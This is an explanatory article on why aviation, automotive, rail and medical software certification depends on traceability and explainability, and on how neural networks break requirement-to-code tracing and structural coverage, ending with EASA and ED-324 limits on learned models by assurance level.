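# Explainability and requirement traceability in certifying safety-critical machine learning

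## Why certification assumes explanation and tracing

Certification is a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. For a safety-critical system, one whose failure can kill or injure people, the third party is usually a public authority or an assessor independent of the maker. Airliners have carried software under that arrangement since the early 1980s, and the industry and its regulators have since settled on a method for approving it. The method assumes that people can understand the design and can trace each piece of the program to a requirement that calls for it. Machine learning strains both assumptions, because the finished program's behavior comes from training on data and no programmer writes it down.

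*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from French aircraft, rail and car companies, defines a requirement as an identifiable element of a function's specification that engineers can validate and against which they can verify an implementation. Validating a requirement means checking that it is the right thing to ask for, and verifying an implementation means checking that it meets the requirement. Both are part of development assurance, which the glossary of the aviation news outlet The Air Current defines as a set of processes that give confidence that a system performs its intended function and is free of unacceptable unintended behaviour. It is harder to gain confidence that a system is free of such behaviour, and most tracing is done for that purpose.

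A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that are fitted to data. Suppose engineers want a camera to tell aeroplanes from birds and drones. They collect images, and people label each one with the right answer. The model starts with arbitrary parameters and computes an answer for every image. A training algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the parameters θ to make the average loss L(h_θ(x), u) as small as possible over all pairs of an image x and its label u, where h_θ is the model and L measures how far its answer is from the label. Delseny and colleagues give three reasons why the trained model may differ from the function people wanted: the chosen family of models may contain no close match, the training data are only a sample of the world, and the search may stop at parameters that are only locally best. Once the model performs well enough on new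 images, the engineers freeze its parameters and install it. On suitable hardware, a frozen model can give the same output for the same input every time, as ordinary software does. Aviation's first certification efforts deal only with frozen models.

### Why the evidence is about process

Aviation cannot establish that software is safe enough by running it and counting failures, because the acceptable failure rates are too low to measure this way. For large aeroplanes, regulators look for a catastrophic failure condition no more than about once in a billion flight hours, which is over a hundred thousand years of continuous flying. Engineers can estimate when a pump will wear out, but software fails because of design mistakes that are present from the first flight.

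Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools to avionics makers, describes the industry's agreed approach as a set of design assurance processes, with specific activities for finding and removing design errors throughout development. Delseny and colleagues call this process-based certification, in which the applicant's completion of a predefined process is itself the assurance that the product complies. This is a strange kind of evidence because it records how people worked, and how the software will behave has to be inferred from that.

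The amount of process required depends on how serious the effects of a failure could be. Early in a project, safety engineers list the aircraft's functions and classify the consequences of each one being lost or malfunctioning. The severity, with some allowance for protective features such as redundancy, determines the development assurance level (DAL). The levels range from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety.

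### From system requirement to test

The main guidance for airborne software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in December 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one means of showing compliance and allows others, so following it is not a legal requirement. An applicant who chooses DO-178C, however, has to satisfy every objective for the assigned level. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, point out that applicants may propose activities other than those DO-178C describes, as long as they meet the objectives and the authority agrees.

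The objectives follow a chain of documents, each more detailed than the last. An invented example shows the steps:

- **System requirement:** the aircraft shall warn the crew if it descends below 500 feet with the flaps set for landing and the wheels not locked down.
- **High-level requirement:** the software shall switch on the warning within 0.2 seconds when radio altitude is under 500 feet, flap angle is at least 30 degrees and any wheel leg does not report "locked".
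- **Low-level requirement:** every 50 milliseconds, a routine shall average the last three altitude readings, compare the average with 500, check the flap and wheel signals, and write 1 or 0 to a named output.
- **Source code:** a dozen lines that do this and nothing more.
- **Tests:** altitudes of 499, 500 and 501 feet, each wheel leg unlocked in turn, and an altimeter that sends nonsense.

A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Engineers record the link in both directions at each step, and each direction serves a different purpose.

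Reading downwards shows that the developers have built everything the requirements ask for. An engineer starts from a requirement and follows the links to the code and the tests. If a requirement has nothing beneath it, somebody forgot to implement it. This check shows completeness only relative to the level above, so even perfect tracing will not reveal that the wheel warning is missing if nobody thought to ask for it. Holloway and Graydon note that no DO-178C objective directly calls for showing that the requirements themselves are complete.

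Tracing upwards from code to requirements shows that the developers have built nothing beyond what was required. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint, states the rule strictly. Code with no requirement above it is a certification finding, even if it works correctly. Developers can still add something that no higher requirement mentions, but they must declare it. In the example, no higher requirement mentions averaging three altitude readings, which an engineer added to smooth a noisy signal. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and the developers must pass it to the people who do the system safety assessment, who may well object that averaging delays the warning.

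Structural coverage is a check that does not depend on trace links, which people can record incorrectly. Engineers run the tests written from the requirements and measure how much of the code's structure those tests exercise. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there, unless it is meant to stay inactive in a given installation, which the developers have to justify. Coverage has several levels, each stricter than the last. The decision in the example has three conditions: altitude low, flaps down, and wheels not locked. Statement coverage requires every line to run, and one test in which the warning comes on may be enough. Decision coverage requires the decision to come out both true and false, which takes a second test. Modified condition/decision coverage requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For three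 conditions, that takes at least four tests: one with all three true, and one more for each condition made false.

The links are also useful after the software enters service. If a crew reports a late warning, an investigator can trace it to the high-level requirement that specifies 0.2 seconds, then to the averaging routine, and then to the record of who reviewed the derived requirement and what they thought of it. DO-178C's configuration management objectives support this by making it possible to identify and rebuild the exact version on the aircraft. The engineers who repair the fault can also use the links to see which other requirements the repair affects.

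Delseny and colleagues describe the FAA's 2016 "Overarching Properties" initiative, which tried to reduce all of this to three properties. Intent means that the defined functions are correct and complete with respect to what people want. Correctness means that the implementation does what the definition says under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation that the definition does not call for has no unacceptable effect on safety. Innocuity is less strict than the rule about extra code, because it permits unrequested parts if someone can show they do no harm.

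### How the demands thin out

DO-178C does not ask for the whole chain at every level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | Main additions to the level below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | High-level requirements that trace to system requirements; tests of the finished program against them, abnormal inputs included |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Low-level requirements; source code that traces to them; tests against them; statement coverage |
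| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Decision coverage; further checks of verifiability and of fit with the target computer; many more checks by someone other than the author |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision coverage; verification of machine code that traces to no line of source code |

Level E has no objectives, and the number added at each higher level varies widely. Level C adds thirty-six to those of Level D, including almost all the objectives for code-level tracing. Level A adds only two to those of Level B, and otherwise differs in requiring a second person to do more of the checking.

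At level D, the FAA does not count the design description and source code as part of the type design data, the record that defines the approved product. Approval at this level depends mainly on tests against high-level requirements and very little on an outsider reading the code. The two assumptions therefore matter most from level C upwards.

### The argument that DO-178C leaves out

DO-178C lists many objectives but gives very few reasons for them. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the missing argument as an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports a conclusion about a system. They kept close to the text, speculated as little as they could, and offered the result as one possible reconstruction. Reviewers at the FAA and at public meetings raised no strong doubts about its fidelity.

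The main argument for level D software in DO-178C is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety because the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements, and the executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements. Both premises are about correctness, while the conclusion is partly about safety. In general that inference is a bad one, because correct software can be dangerous. Holloway and Graydon find that it holds here only on the assumption that a separate safety process has already put everything safety needs into the requirements and will examine derived requirements as they come up. Without that assumption, developers could follow DO-178C and correctly implement a hazardous requirement. They also doubt whether the safety process can stay separate from software development as software takes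 over more of an aircraft's functions.

Holloway and Graydon divide the case into a main argument and a confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the evidence in the main argument. They first put low-level requirements in the main argument but later moved them to the confidence argument, and several DO-178C experts agreed with the change. If that placement is right, tracing down to the code is a reason to believe that the tests and reviews have shown what they appear to show, rather than a premise of the claim that the software is safe. Developers might then be able to supply the same confidence in another way, which is roughly what most proposals for certifying learned models attempt.

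It is hard to know how much confidence is needed, and of what kind. Holloway and Graydon searched DO-178C and its supporting document for the warrant behind each step, the explanation of why the premises suffice for the conclusion, and mostly found none. They had to write placeholders to the effect that meeting the listed objectives is sufficient for the level. Members of the committee that produced DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed much less on why, and less still on why a given objective belongs at a given level. Anyone who wants to replace code tracing therefore has no authoritative statement of what the replacement must achieve. In an earlier paper that the report reprints, Holloway similarly concluded that without the reasons, it is hard to decide whether an alternative gives equivalent confidence.

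### The assumption nobody wrote down

DO-178C explicitly requires tracing, with objectives and data for it, but none of its 71 objectives requires an explanation of the software. The need for one shows only in how people meet the objectives. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists review as a form of verification alongside testing and analysis. Reviewers read the low-level requirements to judge whether they are accurate and consistent, and read the source code to judge whether it complies with them. At levels A and B, the reviewer often has to be someone other than the author. These reviews assume that a competent person can understand the design without having written it.

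*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee drafting aviation's first standard for machine learning, makes this assumption explicit. It describes conventional engineering as knowledge-based, working from requirements and models. Humans design the software and hardware for other humans, so the design is explainable and auditable, and the source code is traceable to functional requirements. The presentation contrasts this with machine learning, in which data drives the engineering, people cannot directly understand the model's design, and a machine develops the low-level design, which does not trace directly to functional needs.

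The committee's second point describes an ideal, and certified aircraft already depart from it in places. Delseny and colleagues give the example of commercial processors, which are so complex that the engineers who build them into avionics must treat them partly as black boxes. Authorities accept these processors because they have been used widely for a long time, the rate of newly discovered faults is falling, and testing the software that runs on them also tests the processors. Delseny and colleagues doubt that a learned model could be accepted on the same grounds. Unlike a processor, which has a precisely defined set of instructions and millions of users, a learned model for one aircraft function does a single job in far more variable conditions. Still, the example shows that regulators have sometimes accepted a component that the applicant could not fully explain, when other evidence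 was strong enough.

### Explanations for whom

"Explainability" covers several different needs, and arguments about it become confused when people have different audiences in mind. In a concept paper of March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defined it as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing. EASA identifies four groups who need this and divides them by the kind of information they want. Developers, certifiers and those who analyse afterwards what the system did all want great detail about its inner workings, and they have time to study it. Pilots and air traffic controllers, who work with the system in operation, need information that fits the task in hand.

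Delseny and colleagues show how widely the explanations people need can differ. When an automated system hands control back to a person, that person must very quickly grasp the situation, the reason for the handover and the available actions. Explaining the model's internal logic at that moment is unnecessary and may do harm by slowing the reaction. An accident investigator has more time and needs to find the root cause and how far the fault extends, because a repair that covers only the observed case leaves the fault in other cases. A certifier must assess the design before any accident and wants grounds for confidence about cases that nobody has yet seen.

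With conventional software, the developer, the certifier and the investigator can largely rely on the same documents, because they can all read the requirements and code, while the operator gets a manual and a display. A learned model has no equivalent text that they can all read, so a method that satisfies one audience may not help another. A cockpit display that highlights the part of an image that triggered a warning may help a pilot decide whether to believe the warning, without telling the certifier how the model will handle the next image. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, again asks for a level of explanation that suits the context, and concedes that the flow-down of requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour.

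### Other industries

The same pattern appears outside aviation, though the labels and the degree of obligation differ. Delseny and colleagues explain that no authority certifies individual items of car equipment. A new vehicle model must meet national and international norms, and manufacturers voluntarily follow ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Its software provisions resemble those for avionics, with several tiers of requirements, strict traceability between them, tests at each tier and configuration management. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry and the basis for several sector standards, grades software by safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 and recommends tracing both forwards and backwards between the stages of development. IEC 62304, for medical device software, requires manufacturers to trace system requirements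 to software requirements, tests and the measures that control risk. It requires detailed design of every software unit only for class C, where a failure could cause death or serious injury. The class letters run in the opposite order to aviation's, which often causes confusion.

European railways add an independent assessor, who reports on how the developers designed the hardware and software to meet their requirements. EN 50128, the 2011 railway software standard since replaced by EN 50716, was unusual in taking an early position on artificial intelligence. It described AI techniques as potentially effective for predicting faults and supporting maintenance, but recommended them only at SIL 0, the lowest level.

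## Where a learned model breaks the chain from requirement to code

For a car that must brake when a person crosses its path, the system requirement is easy to write, and so is the one below it, that the camera software shall detect all pedestrians within 10 metres. Next would come a low-level requirement, as in the landing-gear example, but nobody can write one for detecting pedestrians, which is largely why engineers use machine learning. The missing requirement causes some of the problems further down the chain, but the others would remain even if someone could write it.

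### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

Delseny and colleagues tried to define "pedestrian" using a dictionary. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out anyone in a wheelchair. Writing "person" instead fixes this, but the dictionary defines "person" using "human", which leads to more words that need defining. They concede that every definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It rarely matters in ordinary avionics, because a phrase such as "radio altitude under 500 feet" refers to a number that an instrument supplies. A camera supplies a grid of brightness values, which is very hard to relate to the word "pedestrian".

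Aviation has the same difficulty with runways. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, point out that no text or engineering model can list every way a runway may look across all weather, lighting and sensor biases. Developers therefore collect millions of images and hope that the data will supply what the written requirement leaves out.

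Engineers can still write parts of the requirement. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, sort these partial specifications by their logical form:

- **A sufficient condition** picks out things that belong to the class. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, is very probably a pedestrian. A person in a wheelchair fails the condition and is a pedestrian all the same.
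- **A necessary condition** rules things out. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall. A year earlier, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, had suggested nine, which gives some idea of how firm such rules are.
- **An invariant** names a change to the input that must leave the answer alone. If F is the classifier and g shifts the picture one pixel to the right, then F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I.

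Rules of this kind are valuable because they cover unlimited numbers of images, including images that nobody has collected, but they have what Salay and Czarnecki call a grounding problem. An engineer can write the sufficient condition in formal logic, with symbols for leg, arm, torso and head, but checking it against a real picture requires a definition of a leg in pixels, which nobody has. The difficulty comes more from the human category than from the sensing. Engineers can, for example, fully specify the requirement "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" and meet it with radar, laser ranging and conventional code.

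The labelled images determine whatever the partial rules leave open. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the dataset has to count as part of the specification and meet the usual requirements for one, such as correctness, completeness and consistency. It must also represent the real environment. If the labellers never marked wheelchair users as pedestrians, the dataset in effect excludes wheelchair users from that category, and no requirements document records the decision.

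Salay and Czarnecki agree that datasets need requirements of their own but deny that a training set can stand in for a specification. The set is finite, nothing guarantees that its cases resemble the rest, and dangerous cases are often rare. Training does not count as verification either. The algorithm fits the model to the training set, so the model's agreement with that set is not independent evidence that the model is correct. Later proposals try to address these problems by tracing requirements to carefully specified data.

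### Borrowing the definition from human eyesight

Another approach leaves the object undefined and requires only that the software recognise it in poor images as well as people do. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) develops this approach for recognising cars in photographs. Its rule is that if a change to an image does not affect a human's decision, it should not affect the software's.

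They first needed a measure of image change that does not depend on the kind of change. They used two existing measures of image quality. One detects whether a viewer could notice any difference, and the other, visual information fidelity (VIF), scores how much of the original picture's information survives. Their visual change Δv is 0 if the difference is invisible or improves the picture, and 1 − VIF otherwise, so a value near 1 means that little of the original information is left.

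To choose realistic changes, Hu and colleagues went through a 1,470-entry checklist of computer vision hazards, kept 954 entries, and settled on eight alterations that software can apply to a photograph: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, colour shift, colour jitter, compression and random noise. About 2,000 people recruited online then saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and chose "car" or "not car". Each alteration had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image. The researchers looked for the value of Δv at which human performance fell significantly.

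People's accuracy on frosted pictures held until Δv = 0.84, and the consistency of their answers held until 0.91. These limits give two requirements that a computer can check. Up to 0.84, the software must be at least as accurate on frosted pictures as on the originals. Up to 0.91, frost must not change the software's answers more often than a barely visible alteration does. The second requirement needs no labels because it compares the software's answers only with each other.

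None of the 13 published image classifiers tested met the requirements at 95 per cent confidence. The shortfalls varied widely. One model for small, low-resolution images fell from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent accuracy when the contrast changed, while ResNet50, a widely used network for larger photographs, lost only half a percentage point on images with frost.

A model passes only if its estimated loss of accuracy plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less. For ResNet50 with random noise, the estimated loss was 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. With that much uncertainty, a model would have to score about one percentage point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones to pass. ResNet50 cannot do so, because it already gets 99.5 per cent of the clean ones right. The sizes of the losses are therefore better evidence than the uniform failure.

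The method is an incomplete specification. It compares a model with its own performance on clean pictures, so a poor model can comply. In a small example from Hu and colleagues, a network recognises one in three original pictures and one in three brightened versions, and it meets the accuracy requirement. The limits are also specific to one population of images. For frost, the accuracy limit is 0.84 on the larger photographs and 0.61 on the small ones. The experiments only classified images as car or not-car and did not locate anything in the scene. Hu and colleagues also dropped the checklist entries about time because altering a single image cannot represent them, yet recognising that a person is *crossing* the road depends partly on time. The definition of a car still depends on the unwritten judgement of the people who labelled the pictures.

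### No weight answers to a requirement

Suppose that the data are good, the training has gone well, and an auditor traces the chain upwards from the code. In a neural network, each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the result through a simple function to the next layer. The code for this is short and traces easily to a requirement to compute weighted sums. The network's behaviour, however, comes from the weights, of which there may be hundreds of millions.

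*AFE 87* (2020), a report by the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) with project members from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, explains that engineers can extract every weight and connection in a learned model but may be unable to trace them back to a requirement, because a list of them does not describe the intended behaviour. Vidot and colleagues go further, saying that nobody can establish the relationship between the requirements and the learned parameters.

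Weights are hard to trace to individual requirements because the training algorithm adjusts them all together. Each weight is a compromise among many pictures, and its effect depends on the other weights. A developer could technically satisfy the traceability rule by recording that every weight implements "detect all pedestrians". That record would be true but useless, because reviewers find extra code by looking for code with no link to a requirement, and here a weight that responds to shopping trolleys would have the same link as one that responds to pedestrians.

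Retraining could break even a better link between a requirement and part of a network. Salay and colleagues explain that training can produce different parameters even on the same data, and that two networks may behave alike but have very different internal structures. A small change to the training set can change the structure arbitrarily. An engineer who had worked out what each part of a network did might have to start again after retraining.

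*Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017) collects short position papers on tracing research. In one of them, Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán ask where a link from a requirement should end, using the example of a car that must stop for crossing pedestrians. They ask whether the link should point to specific parts of the network or to the training examples, such as a set of one million pictures of crossing pedestrians. They name three possible end points: a "safety cage" around the network, the inside of a human-interpretable model of the network, and the examples used to train and test it. Their paper does not answer the question, but announces a literature review and discussions with industry.

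Each end point has a drawback. A link into the network is only as good as the method used to explain the network. A link to the training examples is easy to record and helps an investigator find out what went into the model, but if the dataset is part of the specification, the link only connects one part of the specification to another and never reaches the program. A safety cage is conventional code and can be traced in the conventional way, but that trace covers only the requirements on the cage and leaves the network inside untraced.

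Developers also lose the practical help that trace links give. In the same volume, Patrick Mäder reports an experiment in which 71 people did programming tasks on two existing software projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. With links, they worked 24 per cent faster on average and produced 50 per cent more correct solutions. Those projects consisted of ordinary code. When a network misses a pedestrian, its developer has no link to follow to the faulty part, and there may be no faulty part in the ordinary sense.

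### One test can cover all the code

Structural coverage was the check that did not depend on people recording links correctly. AVSI describes requirement-based testing combined with a transparent design as the basis for claiming both that the software does what it should and that it does nothing else. For a neural network, structural coverage does not support either claim.

A network with two units is enough to show why. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on its weighted sum if the sum is positive and passes on 0 otherwise. Let the network take one number x and compute

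- unit 1 = max(0, x)
- unit 2 = max(0, x − 1)
- output = unit 1 − 2 × unit 2

and let the requirement be that the output is a score between 0 and 1 for every x.

| x | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Within 0 to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 (off) | 0 (off) | 0 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (on) | 0 (off) | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | 2 (on) | 1 (on) | 0 | yes |
| 5 | 5 (on) | 4 (on) | −3 | no |

Programmers normally write such a network as a loop that runs the same few lines for every unit, including the decision "is the sum positive?" The single input x = 0.5 executes every line and makes the decision true for unit 1 and false for unit 2, which completes decision coverage. Because the decision contains only one condition, this input also satisfies modified condition/decision coverage, the level A criterion and the strictest in DO-178C. The test passes, although the program is wrong for every x above 2.

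Writing the units out separately instead of looping helps very little, because the inputs −1 and 2 then put each unit in both states, and both tests pass. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, report the same problem at full scale. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, they observe that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage.

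A network's behaviour varies with which units are on and off, a combination researchers call an activation pattern. While the pattern stays the same, the network computes one fixed linear formula, so a pattern is roughly comparable to a path through ordinary code. Two units allow four patterns in principle, but only three occur here because unit 2 cannot be on while unit 1 is off. A network of 300 such units can have up to 2^300 patterns, about 2 × 10^90, though small networks may have far fewer. If all 300 units are in one layer and receive only two inputs, geometry limits the number of patterns to 45,151. This limit disappears with 300 or more inputs, as in any camera image.

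Testing every activation pattern would still not restore the original check. In the table, x = 2 and x = 5 share a pattern, but the requirement holds at one and fails at the other. When tests miss a line of ordinary code, its author can explain, for example, which requirement it serves. No one can give such an explanation for a missed activation pattern, because no one wrote it for a purpose.

### What a reader of the program can find

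Reviewers can sometimes find a fault that no test has triggered, because they can see what the programmer intended and where the program departs from it. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) uses the sine function, which has a perfect specification, to illustrate what happens to this ability with a learned model.

The conventional program for computing sine first shifts an input greater than π back into range and then adds up the series x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − …, which a reader can check against a textbook. For inputs between −π and π, stopping after the x⁹ term is guaranteed to leave an error of less than 0.008. A reviewer can also find a fault by hand, because the program as printed shifts inputs above π but has no matching line for inputs below −π. At x = −10, the same five terms give about −1,448, although a sine is always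 between −1 and 1.

A ReLU network trained to compute sine from examples between −π and π could have the same kind of fault. Beyond its last bend, the network's output follows a straight line, which eventually leaves the permitted range unless it is flat. But no line of code is missing, and the weights look much the same whether or not the training data covered negative inputs. So a learned model can be hard to read even when its task is easy to specify. Testers can at least compare any output of the sine network with the right answer, but for pedestrian detection they have neither a readable program nor a formula that gives the right answer.

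The loss of traceability matters most for unintended behaviour. Suppose that most pedestrians in a training set are on zebra crossings. The network may come to rely on the stripes, score well on test images from the same source, and miss a person who crosses elsewhere. In ordinary code, a reviewer would object to a line that looked for stripes because it would not trace to any requirement. Vidot and colleagues name biased data, wrong labels and a poor training process among the causes of such behaviour, and say that the usual activities can neither measure nor prevent it. Salay and Czarnecki add that losing the ability to review the logic is especially unfortunate for pedestrian recognition, because everyone is an expert at recognising people and reviewers could spot bad logic without a written specification.

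The sine example comes from a systematic review of research on certifying machine learning, mainly for transport. Tambon and colleagues searched seven databases for work published between January 2015 and September 2020 and got 13,464 results, most of them from Google Scholar. They removed duplicates and irrelevant papers, and two reviewers then screened the rest, first against set criteria and then by quality score, which left 217. Only 14 of these proposed a way of certifying a system directly. The others dealt with single problems, most often robustness or verification, and many relied on standard collections of small images, such as handwritten digits. The review excluded position papers and research proposals, where certification schemes often first appear, so the figure of 14 may be low. It also covers only the early years of the field. Even so, few of the papers it found addressed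 how a certifier would combine work on the separate problems.

### How much of an existing standard survives

The automotive standard ISO 26262 lists its recommended methods individually, which makes it possible to check how many still apply to a learned component. It grades them by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in the 2011 edition, 34 of them for individual units of software, and judged whether each of the 34 could apply to a learned component. About 40 per cent, which would be 13 or 14 techniques, did not apply at all because they concern the text of a program, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes.

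Other techniques need adapting. A walk-through in its usual form, with colleagues following the program step by step, cannot work on a neural network. Many techniques carry over unchanged, mostly those that treat the component as a closed box, such as testing at boundary values. Fault injection also works, since engineers can deliberately break connections in a network and observe the effect. The techniques that the standard highly recommends carried over better on average, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower.

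Salay and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the standard itself, which assumes languages such as C and Java and also fits badly with other mature styles of programming. They suggest that the standard should state the intent of each technique, such as making the program clearer to human readers, and let developers show how they achieve it. That proposal faces the same difficulty that Holloway and Graydon found in aviation, where nobody had written down most of the reasons.

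In the later report, Salay and Czarnecki examined the two causes separately, asking which verification and testing methods would remain usable if only the specification were missing, and which would if only a readable implementation were missing. They gave highly recommended methods double weight and averaged the results over the four ASILs.

| What is missing | Share of verification methods that remain | Share of testing methods that remain |
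|---|---|---|
| A specification | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A readable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

When nobody can read the program, as with the sine network in the second row, 0.97 of the testing methods remain usable but only 0.26 of the other verification methods do. The pedestrian network lacks both properties, a case the report does not score. Any method that needs either property is then unusable, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods can remain. These figures rest on the researchers' judgement of which methods apply, and other engineers might judge differently, but the gap between 0.26 and 0.97 is too wide to depend on a few borderline cases.

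### Randomness is the wrong worry

Another obstacle often raised in discussions of certification is that learned models are not deterministic. Zietsman argues that aviation's tracing rules break down partly because a fixed model given identical inputs may not return identical outputs, and cites sampling-based decoding, in which a language model picks each next word partly by chance. A pedestrian detector doesn't need this step. Delseny and colleagues call learning-based algorithms fundamentally stochastic. That description fits training better than it fits the fixed model that results, because chance enters training through the sample of data and often through the starting parameters.

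A frozen network of the kind in the table above is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and comparisons. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the outputs of such models are neither random nor unpredictable. AVSI warns that claims of repeatability may not be trustworthy even for a fixed implementation, because people may not fully understand its internal states. But engineers can test repeatability without understanding those states, by running the same inputs many times and comparing the results.

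Small variations come from the computer. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum, and a parallel processor may not keep the same order from run to run. Bezzecchi and colleagues also warn of subtle differences between the powerful machines used for training and the limited ones on board an aircraft. Developers can address both problems by fixing the order of the calculations and testing the version that will fly.

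Determinism is useful because it lets a certifier repeat a test and an investigator reproduce a failure. It does not help anyone predict a model's output for an untested input, and AVSI notes that slight disturbances of an input can make a learned model react in unexpected and incorrect ways. A frozen network can miss a woman in a picture every time it processes that picture, yet detect her when the picture shifts by one pixel.

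### Fulfilment becomes a matter of degree

Conventional software in principle either meets a requirement or does not. When a test fails, developers can locate the defect, repair it and run the test again. Salay and colleagues observe that a learned component is seldom fully correct even on its test data, and that designers must assume it will sometimes fail. Strictly, then, no such component meets a requirement to detect all pedestrians. Developers can retrain a network that has missed a pedestrian, but the new version may miss a different one, so at some point they stop retraining and state an error rate.

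Because nobody could write a complete definition of a pedestrian, the requirement becomes a statement such as "detects at least 99 per cent of pedestrians". This average can hide which pedestrians the model misses. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pedestrians, ten of them in wheelchairs. A model that finds everyone on foot but nobody in a wheelchair scores 99 per cent, and so does a model that misses ten people at random. An assessor who sees only the score cannot tell the two models apart, although the first has a systematic fault that may stem from the missing definition.

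The error rate is also an estimate, and it holds for a particular population of images. Vidot and colleagues give the general form of the statistical guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate r differs from the rate measured on a sample by no more than ε, where ε depends on the model's complexity, the sample size and δ. The bound applies only if future inputs come from the same source as the sample. If the car moves to a city where people dress differently or cross in other places, the bound no longer applies, even though the model has not changed.

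The success rate a model must reach depends on what the rest of the system does when the model is wrong, and tracing inside the model would not reveal that. Aviation relies on evidence about the development process because the failure rates it requires are too low to measure, but with a learned model, part of the safety case has to rest on measured rates again.

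## Keeping both assumptions and restricting machine learning

One response to these problems is to keep the existing rules and limit where learned models may be used. The argument for this starts from the limits of testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a hundred thousand hours, a team needs about three hundred thousand hours of operation without a failure, which a fleet or a bank of simulators can supply. No test can show the much lower rate required for catastrophic failures. Confidence in the most critical functions therefore has to come from people understanding the design and tracing it to its requirements, neither of which they can do with a neural network.

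This argument holds even if a network that nobody can explain is excellent, because before the first accident nobody could tell it from one with a rare and fatal fault. Regulators have responded by barring learned models from the most critical functions. Some researchers would instead bar the kinds of model that people cannot interpret.

### Exclusion by criticality

In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA stated that it would initially accept only applications whose ML constituent contains no level A or B items. An ML constituent is one or more learned models with their data processing, treated as a single unit for assurance. EASA set this limit because it had little experience of projects run under its guidance, and because nobody had yet worked out an accepted way to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. These reasons are practical and would no longer apply if the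 missing methods were developed. EASA promised to revisit the limit, and its table of objectives already has columns for levels A and B.

EASA also closed an obvious loophole in the limit. Aviation normally lets developers give an item a lower level when independent equipment protects the aircraft from its failure, so a catastrophic function might run on one conventional channel at level A and a second channel at level C. EASA allows no such reduction for items inside an ML constituent. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret this to mean that a learned model can't be given a lower level merely because it is part of a larger system. Otherwise, a developer could bring almost any network down to level C by surrounding it with conventional equipment. But the rule also denies developers credit when that equipment does protect the aircraft.

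The committee drafting aviation's machine learning standard, ED-324/ARP6983, set nearly the same limit. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE told the FAA that Draft 7 covered airborne systems up to level C, and only if their models were trained offline on labelled examples. Developers cannot use the standard for a system if the hazard assessment gives it a higher level. The committee described the cap as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology.

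The two limits differ for ground-based air traffic systems, which have their own software assurance levels (SWAL). EASA's table puts SWAL 2 in the same column as airborne level C. Draft 7 includes SWAL 2, but EASA's initial limit excludes it, so a developer could follow the industry standard and still build a SWAL 2 tool for controllers that EASA would not accept.

Neither limit fully preserves both assumptions. DO-178C requires tracing from code to low-level requirements from level C upward, so a strict defender of tracing would allow learned models only up to level D. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, offer some support for a limit at level C. They report that earlier projects made learned models compatible with conventional assurance up to that level for selected applications, such as classifying runway signs, and that standard verification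 methods are insufficient above it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants to start lower, with narrow functions such as level D advice to pilots, and expand as confidence grows.

### Whether the limits still stand

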